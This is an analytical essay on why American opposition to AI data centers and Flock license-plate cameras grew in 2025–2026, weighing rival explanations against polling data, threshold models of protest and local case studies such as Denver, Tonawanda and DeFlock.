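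The comparison with company ratings is weaker than it looks. Someone can like Amazon as a store and still think the industry has too much power, and a warehouse offers its neighbors jobs and faster deliveries. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, so people can like a company without trusting it with AI. Masley discounts questions about "big tech" because almost any industry sounds bad with "big" in front of it. This is a fair criticism of a single poll, but the word "big" can't explain why many more voters chose Big Tech as the greater threat in 2026 than in 2019.

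Masley himself attributes the opposition to data centers to years of news coverage. From 2023 to 2025, trusted outlets repeatedly told people that strange new buildings were using up their water and power. Some of the stories were accurate, and some were badly wrong. A Bloomberg figure of 267 percent referred to a wholesale electricity price at one point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant in New York, but it spread as an increase in household bills. When construction accelerated, more people found that their own towns were considering data centers, which they had heard almost nothing good about.

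This explanation doesn't fully account for the timing. Heatmap found the public evenly split in August 2025, after more than two years of such coverage, and opposition then rose quickly. Either the coverage increased sharply after that or faster construction mattered more.

He has also withdrawn one piece of evidence, a survey in which support seemed to jump by 31 points when voters learned that a data center would reuse the same water for ten years. A commenter pointed out that 31 percent was the share of people who became more supportive, which could include people who already supported the project and people who still opposed it. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many changed sides.

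Masley writes only about data centers, but a similar explanation fits Flock well. In Navigator's poll, the concerns voters chose most often, such as the recording of people not suspected of any crime, are objections to what the cameras do.

### A local story without a party line

Mike Caulfield (2026), in *Note on Masley's "I think the data center backlash"*, thinks Masley is mostly right and asks why concerns about data centers became so dominant. Part of his answer is that a data center fits almost any local story. It can be about farmland, a poor neighborhood, or a town that wanted a factory or cheap housing and is getting a data center instead. Opponents can therefore turn their fight into other people's fights. Caulfield calls this conflict expansion, a term he takes from the media scholar Dave Karpf, who based it on the theories of political scientist E. E. Schattschneider.

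He also thinks people heard about data centers before party leaders had told them what to think. Most Americans know which side their party takes on coal plants and wind farms, which keeps either from becoming too unpopular. Data centers had no such partisan support, and many people formed their first impression from dozens of negative stories.

Caulfield suggests that journalists, researchers and influencers gave the subject so much attention partly because AI threatens their own work. As an example, he says the Trump administration's plans for new coal plants got a single round of news stories, while stories about AI data centers never seem to stop. He offers this explanation only as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

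If his argument about parties is right, Republicans and Democrats should move apart once politicians take sides. Politico's polling shows something like that. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that attitudes became more negative and more polarized between January and July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026), opposition rose from 33 to 53 percent among Kamala Harris voters and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters, widening the gap from 7 points to 20.

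This fits Caulfield's argument, but it doesn't prove that voters were following their leaders. Republicans heard conflicting views from theirs, as Trump praised data centers while the governors of Texas and Florida turned against them. Democrats may also have moved further because they tend to worry more about the environment. In Gallup's March survey, 78 percent of people who worried about environmental quality opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't.

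Flock fits the first part of Caulfield's argument but only some of the second. A reporter in any town with the cameras can request the contract and the search logs, so a Flock story is as easy to make local as one about a data center. But Americans already had party loyalties about policing, as the reader who supported the police and opposed the cameras shows. Flock also had little to do with journalists' worries about their own jobs.

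Opinion on surveillance was less partisan than opinion on policing. In 2022, survey research published by dkarpa found that liberals, moderates and conservatives differed little on a surveillance system that could identify protesters. Opinion differed more by age, with 33 percent of adults under 30 approving, compared with 51 percent of those over 60. Conservatives could therefore see plate readers either as help for the police or as government intrusion.

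Defenders of Flock began sending clearer signals in August 2026. In *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow Even More*, Laperruque (2026) describes a flurry of articles from the right within two weeks. CASE, a lobbying group that keeps most of its funders secret, published a report that 404 Media's *Smear Campaign Says Anti-Flock Movement Is Chinese Propaganda* describes as a smear. Fox News used the report in a story claiming that pro-China groups were behind the protests. Masley examined a similar claim about data centers and concluded that the backlash was almost entirely homegrown. If Caulfield is right, Republican support for Flock should have grown after these articles, but the August and September polls cover too short a period to show whether it did.

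### What the explanations predict

These writers don't state all of their predictions, but each explanation implies something about why people object, who objects and when.

| Explanation | Reasons opponents should give | Who should be most opposed | When opposition should grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populism | AI, corporate power, lack of consent | People who distrust AI or the tech industry | As opinion of AI or the industry worsens |
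| Object-level concern | Water, power and noise for data centers; tracking for cameras | People who believe the direct harms are serious | As claims about those harms spread or construction gets closer |
| Political form | Different local grievances in different places | Both parties at first, with a gap opening later | As local stories multiply, before party leaders take sides |
| Salience | Concrete harms that people have noticed | People who have seen or heard the most | Soon after attention to the harms increases |

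The predictions overlap. A long news story about a dry well, for example, could increase opposition under any of the last three explanations.

### The reasons opponents give

In April 2026, Gallup asked people who opposed a local data center to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned its use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs.

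AI came up much less often. Masley reports that 14 percent expressed negative views of AI and 13 percent had specific concerns about it. Some people may be in both groups, so between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that another writer, Zac Hill, puts the maximum at 41 percent. Even at 41 percent, most opponents did not mention AI.

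Fox News got a similar result in July, when voters cited energy use, water use and pollution as their main reasons for opposing data centers (Balara, 2026, *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers*).

These concerns predate the 2026 headlines. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that nearly a third of the substantive open-ended answers from March 2025 mentioned energy demand. Several respondents named projects near them.

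But the results depend on how pollsters ask. Opponents rarely mention AI first, though most say it mattered when asked about it. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia found that opponents' most common words were "water," "resources" and "environment." When it asked how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced people, close to 80 percent of opponents said they had considered all five.

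The LessWrong post argues that people don't know their own reasons. On this view, they dislike AI, big tech, big money, strangers holding their data, and new construction that brings few jobs, and they settle on water as their objection because it gives them something to say. The post points out that power lines poll almost as badly as coal plants, although they do far less harm, and that arguments about the real costs and benefits win over only a few percent of people. Jasmine Sun, a writer quoted in the post, kept hearing "I don't believe them" when she brought up water-saving cooling or tax payments.

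That answer doesn't show that water is a pretext. Someone can worry about the well and also distrust a company's promise to protect it. Distrust of the industry would explain why people believe the worst claims about data centers and why corrections don't change their minds. Masley himself comes close to this explanation when he suggests that people's mixed feelings about AI give them little reason to check what they have heard.

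An experiment could help separate the two explanations. A pollster could tell half of a sample that the state has given a binding guarantee that a data center will use almost no fresh water, then ask both halves whether they would oppose it. Opposition should be lower in the half told about the guarantee if water is a real reason, and about the same in both if people are mainly expressing anger at the tech industry. The survey that Masley retracted looked like this kind of evidence, so his case has a large gap without it.

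### Whether opinion of AI can explain the timing

Selinger and Ramjee support the populist explanation with a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, in which the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. But the share was 40 percent in 2023, when there was no comparable movement against data centers.

The 8-point change in opinion of AI is also too small to explain the rise in opposition to data centers on its own. Opposition to a nearby data center rose by 33 points in Heatmap's polls between August 2025 and August 2026. Even if all 8 points turned directly into opposition, they would account for only about a quarter of that rise.

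Other polls show AI's reputation changing by different amounts. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That would account for a third of the increase. Pew found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to The McDowell News' *Rare Moment of Unity*. Masley notes that this measure has hardly moved since around the release of ChatGPT, so most of the rise came before the protests. Fox News found that the share of voters who called AI frightening or dangerous fell from 16 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2026.

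The most direct comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked about AI and data centers in the same surveys. Opposition to local data centers rose between the spring and summer of 2026, but the share of respondents expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. The share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two-thirds.

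Annenberg also found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 percent and 60 percent. This similarity is difficult to explain if people oppose data centers mainly because they object to AI.

Fox News got a different result in its June poll, where 54 percent of people who used AI at least weekly favored a data center in their area, compared with 32 percent of all voters. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll gave an answer, while a quarter of Annenberg's respondents took neither side, but that difference doesn't obviously explain the conflicting results.

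Opposition to data centers seems to depend more on what people think of AI than on how often they use it. Slides by the polling firm Public First (2026) show that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They are also more negative about other kinds of development, but the difference is much wider for data centers. In *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, Henson (2026) also treats mixed feelings about AI as one likely cause of opposition in Texas.

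People's opinions of AI can therefore help predict who opposes data centers without explaining why opposition rose in 2026. Dislike of AI could still have contributed to the rise if people who had disliked it for years only recently connected it with data centers. In that case, opposition should have grown fastest among those people. If local harms were the cause, opposition should also have grown among people who liked AI. Pollsters could test this by interviewing the same people more than once.

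One opinion of AI did change in the expected direction. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year to September 2026. But this concern is hard to separate from concern about data centers, which cause much of that effect.

Young adults may be an exception to the overall pattern. According to Gallup, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. That change could explain a good part of their opposition to data centers. But polls differ on how strong that opposition is. Annenberg found young adults the most opposed, while Fox found them less opposed than people over 65.

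### Whether data center opposition is about surveillance

Very few people seem to oppose data centers because of surveillance. Gallup's summary of opponents' reasons doesn't mention privacy. The eight most common words in the University of Virginia survey include "noise," "nature" and "jobs," but not "privacy."

Americans worry about AI's effect on privacy when asked about it. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, and personal privacy came last, with 69 percent expecting a negative effect and 6 percent a positive one. But when Fox asked voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, only 2 percent mentioned privacy.

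Some activists connect the two issues. An organizer quoted in the Colorado Times Recorder says data centers run the AI that is "taking our jobs, and spying on us." Pressing Issues blames an alliance between Big Tech and government for both. The LessWrong post also lists other people's possession of data among the things people dislike about data centers. These connections may matter to committed campaigners, but ordinary opponents show little sign of making them.

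Opposition to data centers is weak evidence about the normalization of surveillance, because residents who don't want their town's water used for AI may be as used to being watched as they were before. It is better evidence for the essay's broader claim that people can stop tolerating technology that others impose on them, since Selinger and Ramjee write about lost autonomy as well as lost privacy.

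Of the shared complaints, the one Dayen identifies has the most support. Lack of consent was among the top concerns about Flock in Navigator's poll, and most voters in ARI's poll were concerned about data center deals made without public input. But both pollsters supplied the wording of these concerns, and secrecy was not among the main reasons opponents gave when Gallup asked them to answer in their own words. A better test would be to ask the same people about both technologies and check whether those who feel shut out of local decisions are more likely to oppose both.

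### Whether salience explains anything

The salience explanation is compatible with all its rivals, so a rise in salience wouldn't show which of the others is right. Masley relies on news coverage, Caulfield says that data centers reached people at a high level of salience, and the LessWrong post lists a rise in salience among the causes of growing opposition. The populist explanation also requires people to notice a symbol before they can attack it.

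The more serious objection is that salience may just be another name for the opposition it is supposed to explain. To avoid this, the explanation needs a measure of attention that doesn't depend on whether people object.

Evidence on awareness is the easiest to get. In the Data for Progress polls on Flock, greater awareness mostly produced opponents rather than supporters. This modestly supports salience as an explanation, although the polls cover only one month and the protests themselves may have raised awareness.

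The results for data centers are less clear. In Pew's survey, people who had heard the most were more negative about energy costs, as salience predicts. But CBS News found that people tend not to favor a data center in their area, however much they feel they know. Salience doesn't explain well why people who know little object, though it may explain why better-informed people go to meetings.

In Annenberg's survey, having heard more about AI also did not predict a less negative view of it once the researchers accounted for people's use of it.

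News volume and search interest would better establish the order of events, because both can be tracked week by week. Masley lists headlines and Caulfield compares data centers with coal, but neither counts stories over time. If salience caused the opposition, stories and searches about the harms should have increased first, and opposition should have grown most where they increased most. If the protests came before the coverage, salience would be largely a result of the opposition.

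Even a good count would leave out the other half of salience, which is how much weight people give a harm. Someone can read ten stories about data centers and still care more about rent. A pollster could measure these weights by asking people to choose between pairs of proposed projects that differ in noise, water use, tax revenue and owner. Repeating the poll a year later would show whether the weights had changed. An increase in the weight given to the owner would support the populist explanation, while an increase for water use would support Masley's.

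A comparison with chatbots indirectly supports the salience explanation. The Prindle Institute (2026) observes that Americans are resisting cameras on poles while confiding in chatbots, which can collect far more revealing records. A conversation doesn't feel like surveillance. If people were rejecting surveillance in general, or the tech industry, chatbots should have been an obvious target. But chatbots also benefit their users immediately, unlike a camera on the way to work, and that could explain the difference even if people noticed both equally.

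## How private objections became organized opposition

Most people who object to something do nothing about it. In Navigator's September 2026 poll, 62 percent of registered voters, or roughly 100 million people, were concerned about Flock cameras. A few weeks earlier, about 25,000 people had registered for a national week of protest against the cameras.

Selinger and Ramjee briefly mention two psychological mechanisms that could turn an objection into action. One is reactance, defined as a motivation to restore a threatened or lost freedom (Rosenberg and Siegel, *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory*, 2018). The other is the breakdown of pluralistic ignorance, a state in which many people privately object but each wrongly believes the others accept things as they are.

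### Reactance

In an early experiment, researchers told people which side of an issue to support in writing. Some got the side they already preferred but thought the researchers had ignored their preference. These people tended to move away from their own position, and they moved further if they expected the researchers to choose for them on all five issues rather than only the first.

If people react to plate readers the same way, a resident who would have voted for the cameras might turn against them because nobody asked, and a camera that looks like the first of many should provoke more resistance than one that looks like the only one planned. Both predictions fit Dayen's view that people object mainly to how officials introduced the technology.

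But a plate reader doesn't stop anyone from driving, so it should provoke reactance only in people who feel that it takes away some of their freedom. Eleni Manis, who works for a group that opposes government surveillance, describes that feeling in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026). She says that Americans drive where and when they want, and that "tracking ruins that for all of us."

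On this point, the essay appears to link to a 1975 book chapter by Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm that combined reactance with learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after repeated failure. In their model, people who expect to control a situation first fight a loss of control, then give up if nothing works. A later experiment found this pattern in students who tended to blame themselves for bad events. After one unsolvable problem, they were more frustrated than other students and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and their performance fell.

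The evidence is mixed, however. According to Thoits, both theories predict that people will try to solve a problem they think they can control, but results from experiments on uncontrollable problems have been inconsistent. It is also unclear how long reactance lasts. *New Directions in Reactance Research* describes a study in which people followed a healthy eating goal for a week. Their reactance was just as strong a week later, and some effects lasted up to four months, still shorter than many local campaigns.

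In the 1975 model, the same threat to freedom can lead to protest or resignation, depending on whether people think they can do anything about it. This complicates the essay's claim that such threats make people act.

### Pluralistic ignorance

The essay cites Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, for its claim that public resistance emboldens others. One of the first studies, by Daniel Katz, surveyed White fraternity members. Most said they did not personally object to admitting students from racial minorities, but they consistently voted against it because they wrongly believed that most other members objected.

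People can make this mistake even when they are watching each other. In an experiment by Miller and McFarland, participants who found an assignment confusing didn't ask for help because they feared embarrassment. They assumed the others stayed quiet because they understood the assignment.

Public evidence that others share their objections can lead people to voice them. Miller quotes a 1938 account of how Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, "collapsed like a punctured balloon" once polls showed what voters thought. Zeynep Tufekci, who studied the 2011 protests in Egypt and the 2013 protests in Turkey, argues that street protests and digital media also show people that they aren't alone.

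Learning that others agree doesn't always change what people do. When Chernoff and Davison corrected college students' beliefs about how many HIV risks their peers took, the students reported safer sex but didn't report talking about it more with their partners. Speaking against the police at a council meeting may be more like having that awkward conversation. Miller warns that researchers mostly use pluralistic ignorance to explain effects they have found by chance, and seldom to predict new ones.

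It isn't clear that Americans misjudged each other about plate readers. Opponents outnumbered supporters in YouGov's 2026 survey, but most respondents had been in favor a year earlier, according to the TechCrunch article that Slashdot quotes. Someone who assumed in 2025 that most people accepted the cameras would have been right. Voters in Heatmap's August 2025 poll were evenly split on having a data center nearby. Private opinion of both technologies seems to have changed, so the protests did more than reveal what most people had thought all along. Opponents may still have underestimated how many others agreed with them. The polls can't show whether they did, because pollsters didn't ask respondents what they believed their neighbors thought.

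Visible protest can also lead people to overestimate opposition. Miller describes a study at Vassar College, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal. In a town where opponents of Flock fill the council chamber, supporters may wrongly conclude that they are almost alone.

### How protest can spread

Neither mechanism explains how large a protest will become. A sociological model that is not in the essay helps explain this. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks for that person.

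Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

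If *r*(*t*) is the share of people acting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The share stops changing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

The same arithmetic can apply to council meetings. Suppose 1,000 people in a hypothetical town object to its cameras, and each decides whether to attend a meeting based on how many people came to the last one.

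| Residents who object | How many they need to have seen at the last meeting | Total attendance once they join |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 500 | They never attend | 500 |

By the fourth meeting, 500 people attend. If one of the original 20 moves away before the first meeting, attendance stays at 19, although 999 people still object.

Real protests are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that Granovetter didn't test his model empirically. They ran simulations in which people sometimes act before enough others have acted to meet their threshold, or fail to act once enough have. With a little of this randomness, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 in Granovetter's second crowd has about a 45 percent chance of joining after seeing one person act,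 so the riot could easily continue past the gap.

Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." It is therefore a mistake to treat the quiet years as proof that Americans had accepted surveillance, or the protests as proof that they had stopped accepting it. A small change in who acts first can determine whether people protest or stay quiet, even if nobody changes their mind about cameras. The polls are the best evidence that people did change their minds.

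### Decisions within residents' reach

City councils vote on camera contracts, and planning or town boards vote on data center sites. On a seven-member council, opponents need to persuade only four people, who may worry about losing the next election, so a few hundred residents can decide the matter. Nobody votes on a phone's data practices, and a few hundred angry customers in one town make little difference to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

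Camera contracts also expire, which gives opponents a date to organize around. Even Flock's chief executive says people with concerns should take them to their city council, according to Anderson.

Other local bodies can be just as important. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, describes a utility board near Detroit that halted water and sewer service for new data centers for a year, blocking a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed several council members who had supported a data center over residents' objections.

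State officials can limit what local governments do. Mural reports that Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to prevent it. West Virginia reduced local control over data centers in 2025. States can also help opponents. Florida's transportation office revoked local police departments' ability to put plate readers on state highways, according to The Pulse of NH's *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse*.

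### A camera contract in Denver

Denver began testing Flock cameras in early 2024. By the time a contract proposal reached the city council in 2025, Donald Trump had returned to office and begun a campaign of mass deportation. The council rejected the proposal unanimously, and the mayor acknowledged that the environment was "much different than when the pilot began," according to Stanley.

Stanley attributes decisions like this one to a growing recognition that federal agents could access locally collected data. If that is right, the hardware mattered less in Denver than the essay suggests. The likely uses of the records had changed, which gave council members reason to reconsider even without seeing more cameras on the street.

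The vote settled that proposal but left open whether Denver would use plate readers. Other cities took narrower steps. Police in Evanston, Illinois, cut off out-of-state access to their data after learning that it had been used in at least seven immigration searches, despite a state law that bans sharing it with ICE. In Syracuse, New York, councilors demanded to know how police around the country had searched the city's data 4.4 million times.

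Some councils sided with the police. In La Mesa, California, the council renewed its Flock contract despite furious opposition, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Can Reportedly Access Flock Surveillance Cameras*.

### A data center in Tonawanda

In April 2026, a developer proposed a data center in Tonawanda, a town next to Buffalo, New York. It would stand on the site of Tonawanda Coke, a plant that had drawn pollution complaints for decades before it closed in 2018. The data center would cost about $2 billion and need 300 megawatts of electricity, according to WBEN's *Proposed data center on former Tonawanda Coke site generating pushback from community*.

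Within weeks, the online petition *NO AI DATA CENTER IN TONAWANDA* had more than 5,700 signatures. It later reached 9,493, though some signers may live elsewhere. Signing takes little effort, and people can see from the running total how many others agree before they have to speak in public.

The new town supervisor, John Flynn, told WBEN that he hadn't made up his mind. He wanted the site to produce tax revenue but worried about electricity costs. With his daughter about to graduate from college, he also wondered whether the town should support a technology that might take away jobs.

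Hundreds of residents came to the planning board's meeting on June 3. The developer had just asked the town to pause its review because of a backlog at the state's power grid operator, according to BTPM's *Data center project at former Tonawanda Coke site on hold* (2026). The board let people speak anyway. BTPM's *Residents pack meeting to oppose proposed data center at Tonawanda Coke site* (2026) reports that they raised concerns about electric bills, noise and home values, and that the board then postponed the matter until the developer submits a revised plan.

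The town's state assemblyman, Bill Conrad, said his office had heard from hundreds of constituents who supported a statewide moratorium. He was cosponsoring the bill, but WKBW's *Town of Tonawanda residents share concerns, frustrations* quotes him as saying that "not all developers are villains." He defended the developer for leading the cleanup of a dangerously toxic site.

The legislature passed a one-year moratorium that month (Teirstein and Yoder, *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that paused new data centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year. She then discussed the order with residents at Tonawanda Town Hall (WKBW, *Hochul highlights data center moratorium amid proposal to bring $2B facility*, 2026).

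On August 3, the town board unanimously passed its own one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to BTPM's *Tonawanda Town Board passes data center moratorium* (2026). The board will consider new zoning rules in the meantime.

Residents won a pause rather than a rejection of the project, and it is unclear how much of the delay they caused. The grid study was already holding up the project, which was also six times the size limit in the governor's order. The town's vote mainly added a second barrier in case the state order ends early. But the residents who wrote to Conrad may have helped bring about the state's action as well.

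The developer said it would review its options with lawyers. In Gibraltar, Michigan, a developer has already sued over a one-year moratorium, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*.

### DeFlock

The opposition to Flock also has a national network, which began with DeFlock, an open-source map to which anyone can add a camera. Will Freeman, a software engineer, created it after noticing plate readers at interstate exits, on city streets and on a dirt road as he drove across the country in 2024. He found more in his hometown of Huntsville, Alabama, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeFlock started from one man's curiosity* (2026). Stanley reports that Flock sent Freeman a letter threatening legal action, but that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented him and got the company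 to back down.

The map helps people see individual cameras as parts of a network. A writer for Pressing Issues used it to identify the cameras around Union Square in New York, many of them made by companies other than Flock.

Freeman tries to keep the site neutral. He replaced the line "You're being tracked!" with a plain description of the project, according to 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*. The wider "DeFlock movement" is a loose collection of local activists, many of whom ask their councils to end contracts.

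DeFlock's week of action, from August 16 to 22, 2026, brought these groups together for protests, town halls and information sessions. The Atlanta Community Press Collective (2026) reported that a DeFlock member counted 485 events, including 26 in Georgia, Flock's home state. If the count of 25,000 registrations was accurate, an average of about 52 people signed up for each event. That is small for a national protest but could fill a town council chamber. In terms of the threshold model, people could also see from the registrations beforehand that they wouldn't be the only ones to come.

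Organizers said recent media coverage of Flock had raised attendance. This supports public attention as part of the explanation, but the coverage could not have brought so many people together if local groups had not organized the events.

Intelligence bulletins that 404 Media obtained warned police about the week of action, and some linked DeFlock to vandalism. Freeman says DeFlock has never called for disabling cameras, and that some accounts use its name without permission.

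### Damage to the cameras

People had vandalized Flock cameras in at least 36 states by August 21, according to NPR's review of local news reports. In Winona, Minnesota, all eight city cameras disappeared. In Lorain County, Ohio, vandals damaged or destroyed four of the sheriff's 15 cameras, while activists in a neighboring county lobbied city councils and school districts, according to Axios' *Northeast Ohio's Flock fight escalates* (2026).

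Counting the states where vandalism occurred shows how widely it spread, but not how many cameras it affected. 404 Media put the total at a few dozen incidents, and Flock said it had seen few reports. Even 1,000 damaged cameras would be less than 1 percent of the company's network.

Many people who comment on the damage approve of it. "Not all heroes wear capes," one person wrote under a local news story. When police arrested a 20-year-old from West Virginia, Facebook users offered joke alibis, including that he had been serving at a soup kitchen. On his podcast, Tucker Carlson called the vandals "sober, decent patriot Americans." Rick Wilson, a cofounder of the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, said that he wasn't suggesting people break the law but that they weren't helpless against surveillance.

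Police and Flock condemn the vandalism. Langley says people are "being amped up" without understanding that they are committing a felony, and a Flock spokesperson says the damage hurts the communities the cameras are supposed to protect.

Commenters are a poor guide to what most people think because, as Miller notes, people who post about social issues tend to hold more extreme views than the public. People can also oppose the cameras without approving of crimes against them.

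Adam Heimerman, an independent candidate for Congress in Tennessee, is accused of damaging four cameras, including one near a church with worshipers inside. He says people damage cameras because they feel ignored. He declined to discuss his case but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people were tired of being told "to sit down and be quiet and write a letter." The timing of the damage in La Mesa fits his explanation, since it came a few weeks after the council renewed its contract. But nobody has established who did it or why, and people have also targeted cameras in places where lobbying was still under way.

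### Allies with different reasons

Heimerman's Republican opponent, Representative Tim Burchett, also opposes the cameras and has introduced a bill to ban federal spending on them. The ACLU's Stanley told NPR that opposition came from the left, centrists and MAGA Republicans, and that he had seen nothing like it in more than 20 years. The opposition does span those groups, although MAGA Republicans as a group leaned in favor of the cameras.

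Opposition to data centers is similarly broad. Teirstein and Yoder report that more than 800 groups in 49 states oppose about 1,500 planned data centers. In one survey they cite, 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans, which put the conservatives closer to Democrats.

These allies often object for different reasons. Republican officials tend to object to tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats emphasize the environment and resource use. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump got nearly 80 percent of the vote in 2024, residents oppose a 40,000-acre project partly because of its tax breaks. Voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers to protect air, water and public health.

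Granovetter's model helps explain why such coalitions can form. Two people with the same threshold will join a protest at the same moment even if they disagree about everything else, which he connects to the phrase "strange bedfellows." They can also ask a council to vote no for different reasons. Agreeing on a law would be harder, because a developer who gave up its tax break might satisfy some of the Republicans in the coalition but not the Democrats worried about water.

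Party politics could also divide them. Alex Beauchamp, of the environmental group Food and Water Watch, says the campaign feels like the early days of the fight over fracking, which many Republicans opposed at first. After New York banned fracking in 2014, Beauchamp expected other states to follow, but fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials cast opposition as an attack on energy production and workers. Only five states have a ban today. Heatmap reports that fracking was never as unpopular as data centers are now, so anyone trying to divide this coalition would have more voters to win over.

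## What the opposition has changed so far

Between January 2025 and October 22, 2026, 284 local governments in the United States canceled or declined to renew a contract for license plate readers, according to a database from the Institute for Justice (2026). In November 2026, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to end its Flock contract and shut the cameras off. Some of the council members had once supported the program, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

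Michigan Public (2026) reports that Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. If each of the 284 local governments in the database accounts for one agency, about 6 percent have left in 22 months. Flock's 120,000 cameras average 24 per agency if private customers are ignored, so 284 departures would remove nearly 7,000 cameras.

### How the counts fit together

Several groups count the cancellations, and their totals seem to conflict. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had recorded 214 cities and counties by the end of August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Common Dreams (2026) reports that the Ban Flock Cameras project had found 82 by May. In late September, De Dora and Villegas Bravo cited DeFlock's figure of more than 130 cities.

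| Who counted | Total | Period | What the list covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras, via Common Dreams | 82 | August 2021 to May 2026 | Flock contracts that ended |
| Secure Justice, via TechSpot | 214 | 2021 to late August 2026 | Flock contracts that ended, and suspensions |
| DeFlock, via De Dora and Villegas Bravo | More than 130 | Cited in late September 2026 | Cities that ended Flock contracts |
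| Institute for Justice | 284 | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | Contracts with any plate reader vendor, without pauses or switches to another vendor |

Most of these lists have fairly similar counts for the same dates. For the years before 2026, Secure Justice lists 49 cases and Ban Flock Cameras lists 43. At least 89 of the Institute for Justice's entries date from September or October 2026, which leaves at most 195 through August. That is slightly below Secure Justice's 214, as expected, because the Institute for Justice's list starts later and leaves out pauses.

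DeFlock's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. It counts only cities, while about a quarter of those 89 recent entries are counties. But it also covers only 20 states, and Ban Flock Cameras had already found cancellations in 28 by May, so DeFlock's total was probably out of date or used a stricter definition.

All the lists are rough. Newburgh, New York, appears twice in the Institute for Justice's database. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* dates each case by the vote, announcement or news report, so a city can be on the list while its cameras are still running. The digital rights group EFF named Denver among at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, canceled or rejected Flock programs in 2025. Denver's council did reject a contract, but the mayor then approved a new one on his own.

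### The jump in August

Secure Justice recorded 90 cancellations in August 2026, four times as many as in July and more than in the previous seven months combined. National coverage of the cameras had peaked between July 30 and August 10. Cancellations therefore rose sharply just after coverage did, as Selinger and Ramjee's explanation would predict. But DeFlock's national week of protest was also in August, and the monthly totals can't separate the effect of the organizing from that of the news.

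Cancellations seem to have slowed since then, from about three a day in August to fewer than one and a half in October. The Institute for Justice lists at least 59 in September and 30 in the first 22 days of October. However, the August figure comes from a different list, and researchers may still be adding recent cases. At October's pace, Flock would lose about 500 local governments in a year, or a tenth of its police customers.

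### New contracts and renewals

A Flock spokesperson said in late August that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, according to TechSpot, but the company didn't disclose how many customers it had added.

If "nonrenewals" meant all 165 endings that Secure Justice had recorded for the year, Flock would have signed about 1,650 cities in eight months, a third as many as all its current police customers. That seems unlikely, so Flock may have counted only contracts that ran out. In the Institute for Justice's 89 recent entries, 61 governments ended a contract early, 26 let it expire or stopped funding it, and two canceled before installing the cameras. If the 165 endings followed the same pattern, about 48 were nonrenewals and Flock signed about 480 new cities. It would still have gained roughly three cities for each one it lost through the end of August.

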